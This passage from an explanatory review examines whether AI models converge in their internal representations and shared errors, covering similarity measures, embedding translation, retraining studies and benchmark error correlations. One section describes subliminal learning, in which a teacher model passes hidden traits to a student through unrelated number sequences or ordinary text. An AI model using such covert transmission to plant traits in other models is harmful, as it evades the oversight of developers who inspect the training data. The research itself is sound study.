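These results led to the Aristotelian hypothesis that capable networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also measured similarity with a variant of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs and is sensitive to their exact distances. The raw values were near 1, but after the correction they were no higher than chance for most pairs of models.

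*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, objects that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. The paper adds a global score that doesn't depend on exact distances. The score counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After the shuffling correction, this score still rose with capability, as mKNN did.

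The researchers then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. As they demanded closer agreement, both scores fell and their trends flattened. They concluded that relations among inputs converge both locally and globally, but that distances converge much less. However, at the middle setting, a 1% difference in a link's length between the two models cuts the link to 37% of its full weight, and at the strictest setting, the same difference cuts it to practically zero. Hardly any two separately trained networks could score well under such strict settings, so the flat trend there is weak evidence about distances in general.

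Shi and colleagues also doubt that the spanning tree adds much. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The overlap of the trees therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but it was unclear whether they did so more often in larger models.

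Their lattice representation hypothesis is that the studies disagree because they use tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on the order of the distances is a weaker test than agreement on the distances themselves. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on spanning trees are weaker still, and neither implies the other. The whole set of tests that two models pass then defines what they share. This is more a framework for interpreting the earlier studies than a prediction.

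The framework doesn't imply that vision and language models pass the intermediate tests. In the theoretical model of Shi and colleagues, two networks rank distances in the same order but stretch them differently, which would explain why neighbours match better than distances. The researchers tested this on 136 pairs of real vision and language models by fitting a rising curve that converts one model's distances into the other's. The best curve typically explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line, so the models also differ in which inputs they place closer together.

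### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction can itself remove a global trend. CKA has a higher baseline for layers whose representations spread over more directions. When the score is a maximum over layers, the layers with the highest baseline tend to set the threshold, even if other layers have the highest real score. If this baseline grows faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can flatten or reverse the trend.

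They computed the correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layer pairs in four families of language models:

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The real score grew faster than the threshold only in Pythia, where the trend remained after correction. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

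If CKA leaves out each input's inner product with itself, its baseline is zero in every layer, so the correction should hardly affect it. In the four families, the correction changed this version's trend by at most 0.06, but in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* this version's correlation with capability disappeared after the correction. The discrepancy is hard to explain, but it may be because one paper analysed each family separately while the other pooled them.

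Capping extreme values in the representations before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues did, can matter just as much. With capping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, Shi and colleagues found trends of −1.00 and −0.92. So the rise of mKNN with model size, which survives the shuffling correction, also depends on this step.

### Larger test sets and better captions

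With only 1,024 inputs, an input's nearest neighbour may not resemble it much. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in far larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

If a small collection contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, the vision model may place a car nearest to another car in the same pose, while the language model places its caption nearest to one describing the same make in a different pose. Agreement remained stable when k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories, but that there is no evidence they converge on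 one representation.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall at least partly reflects the scale being compared, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. When they enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly between two vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one small language model trained from different random seeds. A larger collection therefore doesn't have to lower the score, and the steep fall between vision and language models shows that their representations differ more in fine distinctions than those of the other pairs.

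Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in similarity with capability levelled off for recent language models. The captions may partly explain this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, with the vision model DINOv3. On the Wikipedia captions, the correlation between similarity and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.46. On detailed descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened them to about a tenth of their length. Caption quality therefore seems to matter more than length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, although Huh and colleagues had reported a relationship.

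These newer measurements help to interpret the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported. Herbst and colleagues found a maximum score of 0.143 between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia set. With better captions, text-embedding models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match images with captions. But a pair of vision models reached 0.538 and a pair of language models about 0.5, so the similarity between vision and language models is moderate at best by comparison.

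The shared structure also occupies a small fraction of the available dimensions. Herbst and colleagues compressed the language models' representations from thousands of dimensions to about 100 and kept most of their similarity to vision models. The best match was never in the final layer.

The comparison between two language models is more relevant to frontier models, which all process language. Its score of 0.5 means that the two models agree on only half of each input's ten nearest neighbours. The score comes from a single pair of models, one of them built for text embedding, so it is only a rough guide to how similar other pairs are.

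### Comparison with untrained networks

Shuffling removes everything that two sets of representations have in common. But two language models given the same text share that text, and usually a similar architecture, even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) therefore compared 14 trained language models with networks that still had random weights, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The untrained networks were more similar to each other, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar.

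The CKA values alone don't justify this conclusion. Most of the models have more than 800 values in each representation, so width can inflate the scores considerably. By the formula above, independent random numbers give a CKA of 0.72 with 2,048 values per input and 0.84 with 4,096. The untrained networks may score higher just because their representations spread over more directions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested unrelated random networks on the same random inputs and found that their raw CKA rose with width but was zero after the shuffling correction.

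The mKNN scores, 0.592 for the untrained networks and 0.435 for the trained ones, are harder to dismiss. Usama and Chang used k = 5, so the null baseline is 5/799, or about 0.006, regardless of width. The untrained networks therefore do agree on many neighbours, most likely because a random network tends to keep similar inputs similar. Problems with similar wording or format would then end up close together in any untrained transformer, and the 800 problems came from four tests with different formats.

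A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things, since untrained networks can score just as high. But the result doesn't show that training makes models represent the world less similarly. Before training, a problem's nearest neighbours may be problems with similar wording, and after training, problems with similar meaning. Trained models could represent meaning far more similarly than untrained ones and still share fewer neighbours overall, because there are more reasonable ways to group problems by meaning than by wording. Giving one model the problems in English and the other the same problems in French could test this, because similar wording would contribute much less to the score.

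Comparisons of images with captions largely avoid the problem, because an image and its caption have no wording in common. Their low scores are therefore more informative than the higher scores between language models. A shared architecture also can't easily explain why mKNN rises with capability within a family of models with nearly the same design.

### Similar representations with different answers

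Two models can represent a question similarly and still answer it differently. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

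Usama and Chang's models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830), and mKNN showed the same pattern. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the CKA values come from small groups of problems, where CKA is most inflated. Still, these results give little reason to expect that similar representations alone would predict shared answers or shared errors.

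All of these studies use models with public weights. The largest models that Usama and Chang tested have 70 and 72 billion parameters, and many of the others are far smaller. Researchers have done little to test whether the closed models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini have more similar representations. Extrapolating from the smaller models would be risky, since even among them the trend depends on the score, the captions and how researchers process the data.

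## Experiments that retrain models or translate between them

Comparisons of finished models rarely show why the models are similar. Researchers can learn more by intervening, either by training the same model again with one thing changed or by converting one model's representations and seeing whether they work in another.

### Changing one thing and training again

The smallest possible change between training runs is a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All fifty runs used the same collection of English text.

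Accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs at the largest size, which both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and it ended at about 0.5 on two science tests. On a four-option test where the models pick each option equally often, that means the same answer on 62.5% of the questions. Two unrelated models with 60% accuracy would match on only about 41%, a kappa of 0.22, if they spread their mistakes evenly. The reruns agreed far more than such models would, but they could still differ on more than a third of the questions when only the seed had changed.

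Agreement peaked early, at a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, around when the models began to give non-random answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to 0.5. Language models early in training rely mainly on how common each word is, which is nearly the same in every run, and this may explain the peak. The runs did not grow more alike as the models improved, but these models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

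van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical roles, names, sentiment and other properties from the models' representations. These worked about equally well on every run, which shows that each run had encoded the information, though not necessarily in the same arrangement. And since each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, the experiment can't separate their effects.

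In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training or type of image. They then measured how well a linear map from each model's representations predicted people's brain activity. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over the measured points in the brain, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. Size had a smaller effect. Among four smaller versions, going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the correlation from 0.096 to 0.107.

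To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained the same design three times, each time on 10 million images of a different type: everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how similar the models were to the brain, and the highest scores overall came from large models trained on many everyday photographs. The people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs, which gave those models an advantage. The study is good evidence that data shapes representations even when the design stays fixed. But it compares each model with brains, and two models can predict brain activity equally well without resembling each other much.

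### Does the dataset determine the model?

James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, made the much bolder claim that nearly every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point, given enough weights and training time. Betker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI. Image generators that built a picture piece by piece ended up producing the same images as those that gradually removed noise. Betker concluded that architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently a model approximates its dataset. On this view, names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

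Six months later, by contrast, OpenAI responded to complaints that GPT-4 had become lazy by saying that training runs on the same datasets can produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles, refusals, test results and even political bias, CIO Dive reported. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known as Roon also said that a model's personality can change with every training run on the same dataset, and named reinforcement learning as one source of the randomness.

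None of these statements came with measurements, and OpenAI was answering complaints about a product, so it had some reason to stress how unpredictable training is. But the two accounts may both be largely right, because they concern different stages of training. Betker was describing models that learn to imitate a fixed dataset, where every run has the same target. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts and learns from the ones that score well. If the model happens to try a chatty style early in one run and is rewarded for it, its later attempts will be chattier, and it will then learn from those. Small chance differences between runs can grow this way, even though every run uses the same prompts and scoring rule.

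*PolyPythias* suggests that reruns can also differ after pretraining alone. Betker's claim could still hold, because it requires enough weights and training time, and a model with 410 million parameters may be too small. A proper test would be to train a frontier model several times with different seeds and compare the answers after each stage, but that would be extremely expensive.

If Betker is right, models from different companies are only as similar as their datasets, and their agreement is mainly evidence that their training data overlaps.

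### Translation without paired examples

Two text-embedding models usually give the same sentence completely different vectors. Someone who embeds a few thousand sentences with both models can easily learn a map from one set of vectors to the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learned such a map without any paired sentences. Its method, vec2vec, used a million vectors from each model, with the two models embedding different texts from the same collection.

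This is possible if the two clouds of vectors have similar shapes. Suppose the first model's vectors form three clusters, about sport, cooking and law. The distance is 2 between sport and cooking, 5 between cooking and law, and 4 between sport and law. The second model's vectors form three unlabelled clusters, X, Y and Z. The distance is 5.1 between X and Y, 2.1 between Y and Z, and 3.9 between X and Z. The only assignment that fits well is X as law, Y as cooking and Z as sport, and it can be found from the distances alone, without any translated sentences.

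vec2vec finds the match by training a neural network instead of comparing clusters. The network converts vectors from either model into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Four requirements guide its training:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector converted into the common space and straight back should come out unchanged.
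- A vector translated into the other model's space and back again should also come out unchanged.
- The inner products between vectors should survive translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on batches of 8,192 new texts. They translated each text's vector and checked whether the nearest real vector in the other model belonged to the same text. Among five embedding models, it did for 82% to 100% of the texts, depending on the pair. A random guess would be right about once in 8,192 tries.

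Six of the twenty translation directions were hardly a test, because they connect three models whose vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. All three are based on BERT, an older language model, and probably started from the same pretrained weights. The results for the other fourteen directions are more impressive, because almost no texts matched without translation.

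The paper also reports an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 between translated vectors and the correct ones, where 1 means they point the same way. But a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the vectors can be matched to the right texts. When translating from a model called Granite to one called GTE, vec2vec reached 0.87 and matched 95% of the texts, while a simpler method reached 0.85 and matched almost none.

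The translators performed worse on unfamiliar material. Those trained on Wikipedia text and search questions correctly matched between 1% and 60% of medical records in the fourteen harder directions. Translation into CLIP's text space succeeded for at most 35% of texts. Training was also unstable. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two unrelated models fifteen times, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Their main results come from the best of several attempts.

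The main models had only 109 to 278 million parameters. One test involved a Qwen embedding model with 4 billion parameters, and matching accuracy was 92% in one direction and 88% in the other, among 1,024 candidates instead of 8,192. All of these models are embedding models, trained explicitly to put similar texts close together, so it would be a stretch to assume the same result holds for the internal layers of a frontier model that writes code and plans its work.

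### A simpler map gives a stronger result

A flexible neural network might reshape one cloud of vectors to match another, so a successful translation alone doesn't show that the two clouds had similar shapes to begin with. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) repeated the main experiment with a linear map kept close to a rotation. A rotation doesn't change distances, so it can succeed only if the two shapes already roughly match.

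Dar's procedure resembles the example with three clusters:

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters and match the clusters by how similar they are to one another. Repeat this 30 times, because a single matching is often wrong.
2. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched cluster centres. Use these descriptions to pair each vector with the average of its closest counterparts in the other model.
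3. Find the rotation that best fits these approximate pairs.
4. Apply it, pair the vectors again and improve the rotation, many times over.

The method matched 96% to 100% of texts in all twenty translation directions. It needed about 52,000 sentences instead of two million and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec had taken one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, it sometimes found a worse solution that matched about 90% of texts. Using 30 clusters made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The replication covers the same five small models and the same source of text, so it confirms the original result but doesn't show whether it holds for new kinds of model.

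The translated vectors were far from exact. Dar first subtracted each model's average vector, which accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a typical vector's length and makes all of a model's vectors look alike. After this subtraction, the cosine between translated and correct vectors was only about 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The translated vector still identifies the right text because almost every other text is even further away. Near-perfect matching is compatible with the modest neighbour-overlap scores in other studies because a text's rough position can be enough to identify it, even when the two models place different texts closest to it.

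Successful translation proves that a usable mapping exists, and finding it without pairs shows that the two sets of vectors have similar overall shapes. It doesn't prove that the models compute in the same way. One program might store a date as a day, month and year, and another as the number of days since 1900. A formula converts between them exactly, but the programs may still use different methods to work out the day of the week, and only one of them may have a bug with leap years. A mapping also doesn't guarantee that another model can use the converted information, as *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) points out, so researchers have to test that separately.

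### The same method on brain recordings

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied Dar's method to human brain scans. Eight volunteers had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner, seeing each photograph up to three times. For each volunteer, the researchers trained an encoder to give similar vectors to scans from repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for rotations that would map one volunteer's vectors onto another's, using only photographs that a single volunteer had seen.

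The researchers tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. A vector from one person's brain, rotated into another person's space, was closest to the vector for the same photograph 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. This rose to 82% when the researchers combined the rotations into one common space for everybody. Rotations learned from paired photographs reached 88%, so accuracy fell surprisingly little without the pairs.

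Every volunteer's encoder had the same design and training objective, which Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the match. Human brains also share anatomy and much of their development. The result is therefore better evidence for the translation method than for any claim about separately built AI models.

The study also compared the brains with four AI models, this time using paired examples. The best near-rotation from a model's vectors to a person's found the right photograph 29% of the time, and a less restricted linear map found it 51% of the time. The models contain much of the information needed to predict brain activity, but they arrange it differently from the brain. A study that allowed any linear map would miss this difference.

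### Interchangeable layers and recurring features

Researchers can also translate between models in the middle of a network. In model stitching, they connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combined network still performs well, the late layers can use what the other network's early layers produce. Dar recounts that Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and Bansal and colleagues in 2021 found that a linear connecting layer is often enough. According to Dar, by 2022 researchers could sometimes stitch networks without training a connecting layer, by describing each input by its similarity to a few shared examples.

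Unlike similarity scores, stitching tests whether one network's late layers can use another network's representation to produce correct answers. But the late layers may need only a small part of that representation. A network that tells cats from dogs will keep its accuracy if that one distinction survives the connection, whatever else the two networks represent differently. The connecting layer may also compute part of the answer itself, because its training rewards correct answers. And successful stitching is only weak evidence about how the early layers arrived at their output.

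*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the type of architecture predicted similarity in language models' middle layers better than the company or the origin of the training data did. The two types were models that read text only from left to right and models that read in both directions. The result held for CKA, but the nearest-neighbour score was inconclusive. This is some evidence that similar architecture causes convergence, and nearly all leading chat models share the left-to-right design.

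Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. This is compatible with the translation results because two networks can hold the same information but spread it differently over their neurons.

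Researchers now more often look for features, which are directions in a representation that correspond to a recognisable concept. They find them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break each representation into a few active features out of many thousands. The features they find depend partly on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of one Llama model, and only about 30% of the features recurred. A low overlap between two different models therefore doesn't measure how much the models differ. A feature that recurs across two models is still fairly good evidence that both distinguish the same thing, though they may compute it and use it differently.

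Such directions transfer better between models with shared ancestry. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions for ten traits from two variants of OLMo-3. Adding a trait's direction to a model should make it better at predicting text written by a model with that trait. On ordinary text, directions from one variant worked almost as well in the other, reducing error by 57%, compared with 61% for the model's own directions. The study did not find this consistent benefit between models of different families.

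### Traits passed through unrelated data

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggested that models also have structure of their own that other models can't easily decode. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then began to name cats as its favourite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, mostly occurred only when both models came from the same base model.

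Later results are mixed. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model passed on the skill of counting letters through its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the teacher's base model improved from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the skill from direct training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) transferred a cat preference from Qwen to Llama, but the Llama student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student trained on the same numbers.

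*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) is the most serious challenge to the original interpretation. It found transfer between small Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, and between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures but split text into tokens in similar ways. A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, though it seems to help a great deal. The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually also when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

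A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence of private structure, because the training settings may have caused the failure. Comparisons like the one between the Qwen and Llama students, which had the same data and settings but responded very differently, are better evidence. Number sequences are a minor concern for companies that train on each other's outputs. Most training data is ordinary language, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two other 2026 studies in which hidden influence crossed between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers.

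## Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Retraining a model or translating its representations requires access to its weights, so those experiments mostly cover small models. Answers are much easier to compare, and public leaderboards have already collected millions of them. Cases where two models pick the same wrong option are the most informative, because the models can't have matched by both finding the correct answer unless the answer key is wrong.

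### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest study so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses three sets of answers. The first, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. The second, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with mostly ten options per question. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions.

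When two models both got an exam question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, averaged over all pairs of models. If models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, the rates would be a third on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than that.

The résumé ratings have no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. Part of that correlation may come from the human raters, because when a rater is unusually harsh, all the models appear too generous.

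A regression then estimated which characteristics of a pair go with more matching errors:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy with no listed link | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than sharing a company. The architecture effect is hard to interpret because many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned versions of someone else's base model, so two models with the same architecture may have started from the same trained weights. The listed characteristics explained 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face.

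On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers on about four of them. By comparison, two Llama models, one of which appears to be built on the other, matched on 97%. The researchers knew of no public link between text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3. Independent training is very unlikely to explain their agreement, given how much the small *PolyPythias* models differed when only the random seed changed. A shared origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records seems more plausible.

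Agreement on wrong answers can be even higher for specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, since voting also gives weak models the same weight as the best one.

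### CAPA and the rise of similarity with capability

The measure used by Goel and colleagues, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts all answers and not only the wrong ones. It has the same form as other chance corrections:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities for the options. For a single question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. Chance agreement on questions with m options is

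a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If a model puts all its probability on one option, this average is just its accuracy.

If two such models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, then by chance both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

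CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 80% on every question and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. It would agree with an exact copy of itself 65.3% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance at that accuracy, so their CAPA would be zero. If more capable models are more confident, their CAPA could rise for that reason alone. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures.

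To test whether similarity rises with capability, the study sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with models in its band from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, more accurate models were more similar to one another. The trend also held within individual subject categories. However, research on AI-written code has found the opposite.

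Goel and colleagues checked three possible explanations:

- **Question difficulty.** They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions.
- **Instruction tuning.** This is the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.
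- **Architecture.** They compared a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, with transformers of similar size and accuracy.

They conclude from the last comparison that architecture may matter less than data and fine-tuning, but their numbers are mixed. Among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon3 transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, both transformers from other companies. The Mamba model scored only 0.07 and 0.06 with the same two. It scored 0.11 with the Falcon3 transformer from its own company, lower than the scores between transformers from different companies. Among the base models, the Mamba model again scored lower with Llama and Mistral (0.02 and 0.01) than the Falcon3 transformer did (0.04 and 0.02), but it and the Falcon3 transformer were the most similar pair, at 0.06. The comparison has only one Mamba model, from one developer,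 so it is weak evidence either way.

### Hard questions and tempting answers

When some questions are harder than others, even independent models tend to miss the same ones, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. CAPA doesn't correct for this. Suppose the two models with 80% accuracy miss exactly the same questions but spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. They would agree on 80% + 20%/3 = 86.7% of the questions, for a CAPA of 0.62, although their wrong answers match no more often than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by counting matches only on questions both models get wrong.

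It doesn't account for tempting wrong answers. If one wrong option is the result of a common algebra mistake, models trained on entirely different data could all choose it. The difficulty check by Goel and colleagues doesn't account for this either, because two equally hard questions can differ in how much the wrong answers concentrate on one option.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how often models agree on wrong answers with a baseline that accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. Pairs agreed on wrong answers more than this baseline predicted, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the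 maximum. But Tieman and Markou predicted how often both models would be wrong by multiplying their error rates, which ignores that some questions are harder than others. Some of the excess must therefore come from models missing the same hard questions.

The researchers also found that pairs of models with less similar wording shared fewer mistakes. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how many patterns of wording two models had in common. The excess of shared mistakes was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar ones. Similarity of meaning made no such difference. Common habits of wording may come from shared data or ancestry, which would also produce shared mistakes, although the study can't establish this.

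The multiple-choice format can also make models' wrong answers match. Two models that tend to guess "C" when unsure will agree on many wrong answers without sharing any false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this letter preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors after overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the answer. It came mainly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is probably a minor problem for frontier models.

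*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 hard science questions. It estimated the agreement expected by chance by shuffling each model's own wrong answers, which accounts for any preference for certain answer letters. The models agreed on confident errors somewhat more often than this baseline, but with only about a dozen joint errors, the excess was not statistically significant.

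### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. This matters more as models improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the errors in the key remain.

Suppose 3% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and two models make completely independent mistakes that they spread evenly over the options. With a perfect key, their wrong answers would match a third of the time at any level of accuracy. With the faulty key, the apparent rate is much higher for good models:

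| True accuracy of both models | Matching answers among apparent joint errors |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 89% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. A small number of wrong answers in the answer key can produce this trend.

Wrong answer keys are common enough in MMLU to make this a concern. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions contain an error. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several correct answers, so the share of wrong keys is lower. Some subjects have far higher error rates, such as virology, where 57% of the questions checked had an error and about a third had a wrong key. Some models still gave the answer marked correct on faulty questions, which may mean that they had memorised the test.

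Wrong answer keys can't easily explain the whole result on Helm. The leaderboard's agreement rates imply an average accuracy of roughly 70%. At that accuracy, 3% of wrong keys would raise matching from 33% to 40%, well short of the observed 60%. Wrong keys could still explain a good part of the rise in matching with accuracy. Repeating the analysis on questions whose keys experts have corrected would test this directly.

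The same problem affects the best evidence on recent frontier models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, which has a reference label for each pair. The models agreed with the labels 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and joint errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. The correlation was 0.20 among five small open-weight models with an average accuracy of 66%.

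Wrong labels on 5% of the pairs could produce nearly the same numbers even if the models had no shared blind spots. Suppose each model really errs on about 3% of pairs, independently of the others. With 5% of the labels wrong, each would appear to be 92% accurate, joint errors would be 7.5 times as common as expected, and the correlation would be 0.56.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they did this for open-weight judges that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few extra shared errors made little difference. Adjusting for difficulty also barely changed the correlation across all six frontier models they tested (0.465 before and 0.467 after). But their measure of difficulty came from the same weak judges, so it is a poor guide to which pairs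 are hard for frontier models.

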